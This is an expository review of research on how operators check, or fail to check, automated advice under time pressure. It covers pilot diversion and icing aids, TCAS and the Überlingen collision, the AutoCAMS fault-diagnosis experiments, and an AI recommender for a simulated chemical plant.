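On the Cheyenne flight, a pilot who relaxed the limits on turbulence and precipitation got the western route from the same computer that had proposed the eastern one, so asking again could produce a better option. But no setting would make the computer allow for a mistaken forecast, so the pilot had to think of that himself and then know which limit to relax.

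Suppose there is a one in five chance that an aid has left out something so important that all its plans are bad. Asking it for five plans still leaves a one in five chance of having no good plan. If the five plans came from separate sources that each failed independently one time in five, all of them would fail only about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). An operator who treats five plans from one aid like five independent opinions will greatly overestimate how widely she has searched.

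The rise in calls in the strike-planning experiment therefore can't show whether people explored more or less under pressure. The closest measure of independent exploration in the data is how often participants browsed the options, then selected one and created a match by hand, and this did not change significantly. A call also doesn't mean that the participant accepted the plan without checking it, as the best performer's last-minute change shows.

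### Help while the pilot is still thinking

If a finished suggestion can keep people from asking the right questions, an aid might do better to help them earlier and leave the answer to them. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this on diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilots must choose another airport. They gave 32 professional pilots a flight simulator and a tablet that listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

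- The baseline version provided the list in an emergency and nothing else.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports once the pilot had entered the type of emergency, and marked up to three as recommended.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway, and adjusted these hints when an emergency began. It never recommended an airport.
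- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" in the last three versions was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand.

Each pilot faced three situations. In the moderately urgent one, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, and pilots tended to compare the first few airports on the list. In the extremely urgent one, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and pilots tended to consider only the first airport. In the one that was not urgent, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and almost all the pilots came up with options of their own, for example by asking which airports the company preferred. In interviews, several pilots put these differences down to how much time they had.

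This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that time pressure narrows exploration, but it is only suggestive, because each situation posed a different problem and every pilot met them in the same order. When a passenger has a heart attack, flying time matters most, so it is sensible to look at little besides the nearest airport. The narrow search seems to have done no harm, since all but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support.

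### Why six pilots chose Hanover

When Hamburg closed, the aid's first recommendation, Hanover, was misleading. Hanover was the usual alternative, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and in the real event behind the scenario it had filled up. The aid had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. Whenever a pilot raised the question of traffic, the researchers answered that Hanover was running out of room, so anyone who still chose Hanover had not thought about traffic.

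| Out of 8 pilots | Baseline | Recommendation | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of support with the baseline. The increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.02), but the smaller increases with the other two versions were not. In direct comparisons, the recommendation group did not differ significantly from the continuous group (two-sided Fisher's test, p = 0.61) or the combined group (p = 0.31), so the results do not show that hints work better than recommendations.

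The second row is arguably the better measure of whether pilots thought beyond the aid, because two baseline pilots avoided Hanover for other reasons. On that measure, hints alone did hardly better than recommendations alone, and only the combined version matched the baseline. With eight pilots in a group, chance could easily have changed the results in either row.

The pilots' comments help to explain the numbers. In the recommendation group, only three pilots had set the recommendations aside and generated their own options, and the two who thought of traffic were among them. Hints could evidently also steer pilots towards an airport, even though the aid that gave them never recommended one. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, the main alternative to Hanover. Many pilots considered the runways safe but still found the red hard to ignore.

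In this scenario, as on the Cheyenne flight, people followed a poor suggestion even though they had time to look further, so giving operators more time won't be enough to prevent such mistakes.

### Preparing before the clock starts

Pilots decided no faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner than the baseline group, those with hints 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner, although the 85-second difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference also fell just short of significance (p = 0.073).

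Zhang and colleagues attribute the second result to what the pilots had done beforehand. Many in the combined group had used the hints during normal flight to settle on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. When the aid then recommended Casablanca, it confirmed their plan. Pilots who met the recommendation unprepared had to check it first, which used up the time it might have saved.

In terms of the rule for when a check is worthwhile, preparation moves the work to a time when delay does almost no harm. The researchers started timing when the emergency began, so their figures leave out the minutes spent preparing. That is reasonable for measuring time saved in an emergency, but the figures don't show that hints reduce a pilot's total work.

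Preparation also has to fit the situation that arises. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly planned for an urgent landing, and those plans didn't help when the passengers' onward journey mattered more than speed. Some pilots suggested hiding the recommendation until the pilot has reached a decision, which doesn't require predicting the emergency. Researchers have also tried this order in image tasks.

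Later work adds little evidence so far. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), the diversion experiment showed that pilots accepted continuous hints better than recommendations, were less likely to rely on them uncritically and took about as long to decide. The claim about reliance is based on a difference of two pilots. *LeRAAT* (2025) presents a tool that uses a large language model to advise pilots in emergencies, based on live aircraft data, the weather and the aircraft's manuals. Its developers tried it in simulated flights and collected comments from professional pilots, who thought it was promising. The developers had also begun a quantitative study in general aviation. The pilots' comments can show that they find the advice useful, but not whether they would check it.

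## Icing advice and collision alerts that leave seconds to act

A pilot usually has minutes to compare diversion airports, but only seconds to respond if the aircraft begins to stall on approach. The aircraft may also be too low for the pilot to try a second response if the first is wrong. In a stall, a wing or the tail loses lift because the air no longer flows smoothly over it. Ice can cause a stall at speeds that would normally be safe.

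A status display shows this pilot what is happening, such as ice forming on the wing, while a command display shows her what to do about it, such as lowering the nose. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes both as options for an experimental aid that estimates how much ice has changed the way an aircraft flies. With a status display, the pilot has to work out what to do herself, which takes more time than following a command but brings her own knowledge into the decision.

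A pilot's own evidence about ice is often poor. Bragg and colleagues sent a survey to 6,407 regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detect ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot always see the tail, especially at night, and they look only if they already suspect ice.

### An aid that was right 70% of the time

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the two displays with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice causes. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and not at all in four. The aid was right 70% of the time. The experimenters also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

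According to Bragg and colleagues, pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Accurate information lowered the rate to 18%, and inaccurate information raised it to 89%. At 70% reliability, these figures imply an average stall rate of 0.7 × 18.08 + 0.3 × 88.89 = 39.3%, so the pilots would have been safer with no aid. An aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. That threshold is rough, because pilots might treat a more reliable aid differently and the published rates do not distinguish between the two displays.

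Sarter and Schroeder found that both displays helped when they were accurate, but wrong information did more damage on the command display. It also did more damage when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

Stall recovery procedures suggest why. A pilot lowers the nose when a wing stalls, but Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 1* describes the recovery from an iced tail stall as "just the opposite", an instruction its writer admits he has struggled with for years. A pilot who obeys the wrong command may therefore deepen the stall.

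A wrong status message can lead to the same mistake, but the pilot first has to work out what the message implies, which gives her a chance to notice a mismatch. If the display shows ice on the wing while the control column is shaking, which points to the tail, she can compare the two directly. If the display tells her to lower the nose, she first has to infer which iced surface the advice is meant for. Stall counts can't confirm that pilots reasoned this way, but the explanation also fits the result for unfamiliar conditions, because a pilot who doesn't know what a tail stall feels like has nothing to compare the advice with. The US pilots' association AOPA notes that textbooks and aircraft handbooks normally leave out the warning signs of a tail stall and how to recover from it, and that an autopilot can mask the sensations.

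### Why the experiment does not isolate time pressure

All the pilots in the experiment had to respond quickly, whichever display they used. The results therefore can't show whether the command display would have done less harm if pilots had more time, or whether its speed advantage would have mattered more if they had less time.

Drawing on the experiment, Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when a pilot must respond to an urgent problem at once, even at the risk of a wrong action, and a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time. This reasoning about urgency is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. The advice also supports both displays for a stall close to the ground, which is urgent and in which a wrong action may be fatal. Sarter and Schroeder themselves favored status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

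Testing each display under several time limits could separate the two influences. Coury and Boulette (1992) did this in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, with 20 people who learned to identify the state of a system from either a set of numbers or a polygon whose shape depended on the same data. Each person's time limit was then set to all, half or a quarter of their average unhurried time. The effect of the limit depended on the type of display and on how clearly the data pointed to one state. Both displays showed status, so the experiment doesn't settle whether commands are better in a hurry, but it suggests that a difference between two displays at one pace may not hold at another.

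### Showing when the aid is unsure

Warning pilots when a particular piece of advice is doubtful might prevent some of the harm that wrong advice causes. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and a similar icing aid. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence in its advice.

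The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reviews the experiment and reports that pilots who knew only the overall figure, 70%, made twice as many errors and followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

A hypothetical example shows how much this information could help. Suppose half of the aid's advice is marked high confidence and is right 95% of the time, while the other half is marked low confidence and is right 45% of the time. Overall, the aid is right 70% of the time. At the stall rates from the earlier experiment, a pilot who relies on the high-confidence advice stalls in 21.6% of those approaches. If she ignores the low-confidence advice and flies as well as an unaided pilot, she stalls in 30% of the remaining approaches. Her average is about 26%, compared with 39%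 if she always uses the aid and 30% if she never does. The confidence display would make a harmful aid useful without making it more accurate, provided that she can disregard advice she has already seen.

The pilots with updated confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is checking after acting, which suits a pilot who has no time to check beforehand, but only if the first response leaves her enough height and control to try another.

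Reading a confidence display takes attention too. Pilots in both groups had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and all of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price rightly objects that a task everyone fails can't show whether one display takes more attention than another.

Experiments on other tasks are less encouraging. Price had people choose prescription drug plans with the help of an aid, and found that displaying the aid's confidence improved neither their trust nor their choices. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, but that alone did not improve the decisions they made with the model.

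Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's advice on whether a target was present. When the images were clear, students falsely reported a target in 36% of the empty images without advice, and in 63% when the aid was 75% confident of a target. Some increase is reasonable, since targets were more common when the aid was confident. But students who doubted the aid could not check the image again. Pilots in the icing simulator could still feel how the aircraft responded and try something else, which may be why knowing the aid's confidence helped them more.

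### Why crews must follow a collision alert

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report their altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

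In its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, says pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, so warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority. The European Union's rules of the air impose the same duties.

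A crew must still follow the rule when it can see another aircraft. ICAO warns that this may not be the aircraft that caused the alert, and that what a pilot sees of an encounter can be misleading, particularly at night. Under the expected-value rule, looking out of the window is unlikely to reveal an error and has a real chance of leading the crew to reject good advice.

Overriding good advice is especially dangerous when both aircraft have TCAS, because the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If each crew independently did the opposite of its instruction one time in twenty, exactly one crew would disobey in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of encounters, and both aircraft would move the same way. (If both disobeyed, they would still separate.) A crew deciding whether to override the advice can't judge its own manoeuvre in isolation, because the other crew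 is assuming it will comply.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jets' collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

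The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The two planes collided near Überlingen about 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew had a second source of evidence besides the automated recommendation, a controller with a radar screen, and they chose to follow him. But his screen did not show the TCAS instructions, so he did not know that he was sending the Tupolev the same way TCAS was sending the Boeing. When he repeated his instruction, he gave the crew no new evidence about what the Boeing would do.

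Germany's accident investigators identified the descent against the TCAS advisory as one of the immediate causes, and found that international rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions and the crew's lookout as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. ICAO made the wording of its rules more explicit in 2003. With a clear order of priority, a crew doesn't have to decide in half a minute whether to follow the controller or TCAS.

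The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS commands and still died, so compliance by one crew was not enough. Their unit issued a command to descend faster, but it did not switch to a climb command when the Tupolev kept descending. Engineers later revised the software to detect this situation more reliably.

Some evidence suggests that pilots today let training and regulation settle such conflicts. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 pilots answered questions about times when their sources of information disagreed. Most had acted on the certified system, partly because they trusted it and partly because they had been trained and required to use it. Their conflicts were most often about weather, however, and a questionnaire can't show what a pilot would do seconds before a collision.

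### When acting without a check is justified

Urgency alone doesn't justify requiring operators to follow automated advice without checking it. The icing aid gave advice on an urgent problem, but pilots who always followed it would have followed wrong advice 30% of the time. Before imposing such a rule, a regulator needs evidence that compliance leads to fewer or less serious accidents than the best check operators could realistically make in the time available.

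For collision avoidance, engineers can estimate part of this by simulating large numbers of encounters with and without the system. The risk ratio is the risk of a near-collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 encounters in a million would end in a near-collision without the system. If the system fails to prevent eight of these and causes two new ones, there are ten in total and the risk ratio is 0.1. Following the system's advice would then be a good rule even though it caused two of the near-collisions. Crews could do better by disobeying in those two cases only if they could distinguish them from the rest in time.

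Simulations can produce a good average result while leaving out the situations in which the advice fails, so the tests have to include false altitude reports, encounters with several aircraft, and crews that respond late or, as at Überlingen, in the wrong direction. Pilots also have to be able to carry out the manoeuvre within the time the software allows, which for a first TCAS instruction means starting to respond within about five seconds. If they can't, engineers may need to change the instruction or have the machine act by itself, as some chemical plants do when a fault is urgent.

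The exceptions need testing in advance as well. The exception "unless it would endanger the aircraft" is workable because other warnings identify the main dangers and have a fixed priority over TCAS. An exception for any instruction that seems wrong would bring back the check that the rule is meant to remove. The icing aid had no comparable protection, so a pilot who received a wrong command had to recognise the error from the feel of an aircraft already close to a stall.

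Even a well-tested rule to follow TCAS advisories covers only the advisories that TCAS issues. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so other aircraft may be nearby even when the display shows none. Crews who follow every advisory without checking it still have to watch for aircraft that don't trigger one.

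## Fault diagnosis in a simulated life-support plant

Dietrich Manzey and other psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used a simulation called AutoCAMS to study whether operators check automated diagnoses. AutoCAMS hides every important reading until the operator clicks on it, so researchers can see from the log which readings an operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. In Skitka's flight task, researchers could not tell whether students who obeyed a wrong instruction had looked at the gauges first.

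*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulated plant that controls the air in a remote space capsule. It has separate subsystems for oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. These normally run without help, but nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, a master alarm turns red and a counter shows how long the fault has lasted.

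The operator then has to identify the cause and send the matching repair order. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If she orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until she finds the right repair.

An aid called AFIRA gives a diagnosis when the alarm goes off. One version gives only the diagnosis, a second also lists the actions the operator should take, and a third carries out those actions once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

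Meanwhile, the operator records the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and clicks an icon as fast as she can whenever it appears, about twice a minute. These tasks compete for her attention, and complacency appears under such competition, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

### How the researchers scored a check

Several faults have similar symptoms, so an operator can confirm a diagnosis only by opening the readings that distinguish the named fault from the others. Each reading stays visible for 10 seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which steps each check required. The simplest needed two readings, and others needed three or four. The most complex needed two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changes something in the plant and watches the effect. An operator's score is the share of these steps she completes before sending the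 repair order.

Suppose AFIRA diagnoses a fault that leaves the nitrogen flowing at its standard rate, when the real fault reduces the flow. Checking the diagnosis requires three readings: the nitrogen flow, the tank level and the graph of cabin pressure. An operator who opens only the tank level and the graph before ordering the repair scores 67%. One who opens all three scores 100%, even if he doesn't notice that the flow is low. If the check had instead required two readings and two interventions, an operator who opened both readings but skipped the interventions would have scored 50%.

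In this example, the operator who scored 67% was no safer than one who opened no readings, because she skipped the only reading that contradicted the aid. A high average score can therefore include useless checks. An operator who skips one of the three required readings on every fifth fault still averages (4 × 100 + 66.7)/5 = 93.3%.

The score is also based on the assumption that a complete check is worth making. In the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues, the aid was wrong about one fault in 19. Suppose that a complete check makes a fault last 10 seconds longer, and that a wrong repair makes it last 90 seconds longer (60 for the failed repair and 30 for a new diagnosis). Checking would then save an average of 90/19 = 4.7 seconds per fault but add 10. An operator who wanted only to keep faults short would do better to accept every diagnosis.

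An extra 90 seconds of unstable oxygen supply could be far worse for a crew than an extra 10. On these figures, checking is worthwhile if the longer delay does more than 19 times as much harm as the shorter one. The experiments did not specify the harm, so a low score shows that an operator left a check incomplete, but not that this was a mistake. A better reason to count the low score against her is that the experimenters had told her to check.

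### Training with an aid that fails

The Berlin researchers first used a measure of this kind with 24 participants. They warned everyone that the aid might fail, but some participants also received false diagnoses during training. In the test, the aid worked properly for a while and then gave a false diagnosis.

Many participants checked the diagnoses incompletely, despite the warning, and 21% (about five people) followed the false one. Manzey and colleagues report that these people had generally relied on the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly, and that only a minority of those who had opened all the necessary evidence made the mistake. Participants who had met false diagnoses in training checked more thoroughly, but this did not entirely remove the problem.

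When no alarm was showing, people who had experienced false diagnoses still looked at the plant's readings no more often than the others. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so the researchers tested the reverse case, in which the aid missed faults. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained one group with an aid that missed two of ten faults but diagnosed the other eight correctly, and a second group with an aid that reported and diagnosed all ten correctly. They warned both groups about failures. Twenty-three engineering students completed the study.

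In the test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and handled the other eleven properly.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Missed alarms in training made people watch the plant more closely, and far fewer of them overlooked the first unreported fault. By the second, the other group had nearly caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the first group had from two in training. However, the groups were very small, and the percentages in the table's second row fit two people out of 11 and eight out of ten.

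None of this carried over to the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the false one, split almost evenly between the groups. By then, the aid had missed two faults during the test for all participants, one of them immediately before the false diagnosis. Participants who had good reason to doubt the aid's alarms still did not check its diagnoses more closely.

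Bahner and colleagues see this as a sign that operators can judge an aid's functions separately, which is desirable in itself, since an aid with poor alarms may well give excellent diagnoses. In the expected-value rule, the chance of an unreported fault and the chance of a wrong diagnosis are different values of p, and evidence about one need not change the other. But these participants had little reason to trust the diagnoses beyond a run of correct ones, and they had been warned that the diagnoses might be wrong. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of every function that an operator will depend on.

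People who had checked less on earlier faults were more likely to follow the false diagnosis. Those who detected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Overlooking an unreported fault did not predict following the false diagnosis. The two kinds of error seem to come from separate habits, at least in this plant.

### Does a more capable aid get less checking?

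Manzey and colleagues' first experiment compared the three versions of AFIRA. Fourteen people used each version, and another 14 worked without an aid. All 56 were engineering students who had already spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the plant. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks and then got one wrong.

Checking was far more complete than in the study of missed alarms. On average, participants completed 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this share stayed stable from block to block. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues reasonably describe as learning to check efficiently. The 93.5% is not directly comparable with the 60% in the earlier study, because that figure counted all the relevant readings, not just the necessary ones.

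People completed less of a check when it involved more work:

| What the check required | Share of necessary steps completed |
|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Two readings and two interventions | 91.1% |

The drop at the bottom of the table came mainly from the group whose aid carried out the repair. Most operators in this group opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. They sent their repair orders after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 in the other two groups, although all three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses.

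Manzey and colleagues point out that this group never had to control the plant by hand after a repair order, and suggest that the habit of leaving control to the aid spread to their checking. The group may also have checked less because checking delayed the aid's help, since the aid would stabilise the plant only once they confirmed a diagnosis. Users of the other versions had to stabilise the plant themselves no matter when they sent the order. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

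When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people who had an aid followed it. They were split fairly evenly across the three versions: six received only a diagnosis, seven also received a list of actions, and five had an aid that carried out the actions. Only one of the 14 people without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not especially difficult to diagnose.

The aid still helped overall. Its users diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly, and about 98% of all faults when the false diagnosis is included. People working without it diagnosed about 91% correctly on either count. As in Skitka's flight task, people did better with the aid on average but much worse when it failed.

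### Three routes to a commission error

Of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis, seven had not completed the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair.

Participants who followed the false diagnosis might have noticed that the readings contradicted it and decided to believe the aid anyway, or they might have looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues found that participants who detected the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. A person weighing up a contradiction would probably slow down, so the steady pace suggests that those who followed the diagnosis hadn't noticed one.

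The extra time doesn't show that reading slowly prevents mistakes. People may have slowed down because they had already seen that something was wrong.

To get firmer evidence, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, who all used the version of AFIRA that carried out repairs. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis. The experimenters then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how those readings related to each other. They compared the answers with the log to distinguish participants who had missed the conflict from those who had noticed it but disregarded it.

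| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the false diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Left the check incomplete | 7 | 6 |
| Opened everything needed | 11 | 5 |
| – could not report correctly what they had seen | not asked | 4 |
| – knew of the contrary evidence | not asked | 1 |

Of the four who could not report what they had seen, three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. They would have seen the standard level if the aid had been right. The fourth could not recall an important relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. The one person who knew of the evidence against the aid's diagnosis could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

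Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the questions came immediately and only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, since a reading that shows the aid is wrong is more memorable than one that seems to confirm its diagnosis. The three false memories also resemble those of Mosier's pilots, who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Perhaps some participants briefly registered the low flow and later remembered the value that fitted their decision. The evidence for looking without seeing is good, but it rests on four people and on the reading times from the first experiment.

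Incomplete checking accounted for 39% of the commission errors in the first experiment, 55% in the second and about 80% in the study of missed alarms. With so few errors in each, these percentages are weak evidence of how common each cause of error would be in a real control room. Discounting the readings seems to have been rare, but they contradicted the aid unequivocally, and an operator with ambiguous evidence would have more reason to side with the aid.

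The measure of checking counts the readings operators open, even if they don't take them in. An operator who clicks through every reading out of habit scores 100% but would almost certainly miss an error.

### How long the lesson of a failure lasts

The second experiment also tested how people respond to good and bad experiences with an aid. Half of the participants received a false diagnosis at the start. Within each half, some then received five correct diagnoses before the final false one, and others received 20.

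Nine of the 44 people who had experienced no earlier failure followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. The difference is barely statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.049), but it agrees with the first training study. A longer run of correct diagnoses had no detectable effect; six people made the error after five correct diagnoses and five after 20.

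Participants also rated their trust in the aid. Among those who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure caused trust to fall sharply and then recover slowly over most of the session. Their checking did not decline as trust recovered, so trust ratings alone would have been a misleading measure of the failure's effect on checking. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92.0% for people who had experienced no failure.

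That is encouraging for training, but the session lasted about two hours. Operators of a reliable plant may go months without a false diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues point out that a laboratory has to compress such changes into a few hours.

It is less clear why so many fewer people made the error than in the first experiment. Even among those with no earlier failure, the rate was 20%, compared with 36% for users of the same version in the first experiment. Training may explain the difference. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the second experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, states that people could take part only if they passed a 45-minute practical test the day after their first training session. The first experiment required only a questionnaire on the procedures. But the 36% represents five people out of 14, so chance could also explain the gap.

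### What tired operators did with the aid

Tired operators might be expected to rely more on an automated aid. In earlier work on plant control without an aid, operators who had lost a night's sleep opened less information and chose less demanding strategies. The Berlin researchers tested whether the same would happen with AFIRA. Each of 32 engineering students worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., the second after more than 20 hours awake. Half used the version that only named the fault, and half used the version that also repaired it.

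The tired students checked more. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings and took 22.7 seconds before sending a repair order, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds during the day. The difference did not depend on which version they used.

The aid gave one false diagnosis, near the end of each student's second session. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 whose second session was at night (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.037). The seven daytime students had checked less as the session went on. By the time of the false diagnosis, they opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught it opened all of them.

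The students took extra care at night, but they also reported more effort and took longer to click the icon. The researchers interpret this as compensation: people who know they are impaired protect their performance on the task they consider most important and let it decline on the others. They also suggest that checking gave sleepy people something to do. If so, the effect may hold only when the workload is fairly light. Having stayed up all night for the experiment, the students also knew what it was about, so some may have tried especially hard not to fail.

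The result contradicts the idea that people check less whenever their mental resources are low. Tired students could spend three more seconds on a diagnosis because being slow to click an icon did no serious harm. But this doesn't mean that sleep loss improves safety. When the aid was unavailable in the last block, students who had relied on the version that did the repairs had more trouble going back to manual work at night than during the day.

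### How much these experiments say about time pressure

Every operator in AutoCAMS had reasons to hurry. A counter displayed the age of the fault, oxygen could drift out of its target range, and other tasks kept arriving. But these conditions were the same for everyone, and there was no automatic cut-off for checking. The experiments therefore can't show how often hurry caused people to check incompletely or to open readings without taking them in. They do show that both happen when people are moderately busy, so neither requires severe time pressure.

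Participants also had little incentive to hurry. The experimenters paid them a fixed sum, which was 70 euros in both experiments by Manzey and colleagues. A wrong repair led only to some extra work for the participant and perhaps some embarrassment.

The closest thing to a test of time pressure was accidental. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with essentially the same task, in which one aid waited for a fixed interval and then carried out its repair unless the operator vetoed it. People who used this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended what to do. However, operators could not start the repair sooner by agreeing early, so a check finished within the interval delayed nothing. The extra checking therefore may not mean that more automation makes people more careful. In the 2012 experiment, where a quick confirmation started the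 repair at once, users of the most automated aid were the quickest to accept its diagnosis.

The contrast fits the distinction between a fixed deadline and a loss that grows with delay. Under the veto, c was close to zero until the interval ran out. However, Manzey and colleagues warn that the earlier experiment has no clear interpretation because it also had strong practice effects. The two experiments differed in other ways too. A proper test would give everyone the same aid and faults, and vary only whether an early confirmation brings the repair forward and how quickly the oxygen runs low.

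## Chemical plant control rooms and faults that cannot wait

Participants in the AutoCAMS experiments could usually recover from a wrong repair by ordering another one. Operators in a chemical plant may have less chance to correct a mistake, because one failure can set off many alarms at once and a late response can let a reactor overheat. A team led from Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin built a simulated plant to find out which forms of support help operators in this situation.

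Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the plant, which makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Its six sections have 80 alarms between them. The operator works at three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed diagram of whichever section she opens, and a support screen that lists the alarms. The 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked in four groups:

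- The first group had procedures on paper, and every alarm appeared in white.
- The second had the same paper procedures, with alarms coloured by priority.
- The third had coloured alarms and could open the procedures on the support screen.
- The fourth had everything the third had, plus a panel of recommendations from an AI system.

Each participant faced three faults in the same order and spent 15 to 18 minutes on each. First, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow into the tank by hand. Next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup and slow a pump while the backup started up. In the third scenario, a temperature controller failed and the manual control for the cooling water didn't work either. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a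 colleague dealt with the fault on site. The goal was to keep a pressure switch from tripping during the 18 minutes after the first alarm.

No group had more time than another, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants were probably most rushed during the third fault, but it was also the hardest and always came last.

### How the recommendation system worked

The AI system had two main parts. One was an influence diagram, a model that experts build from their knowledge of the plant and its physics. It estimates how likely each fault is, given the current readings, and then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

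EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | e)

Here a stands for an action, h for a possible fault and e for the readings. Suppose the readings make a failed valve 80% likely and a faulty sensor 20% likely. If switching to the backup has a utility of 10 when the valve has failed and −5 when the sensor is faulty, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. The system compares this with the expected utility of every other action, then shows the operator the probable cause and a shortened procedure, sometimes before any alarm has gone off.

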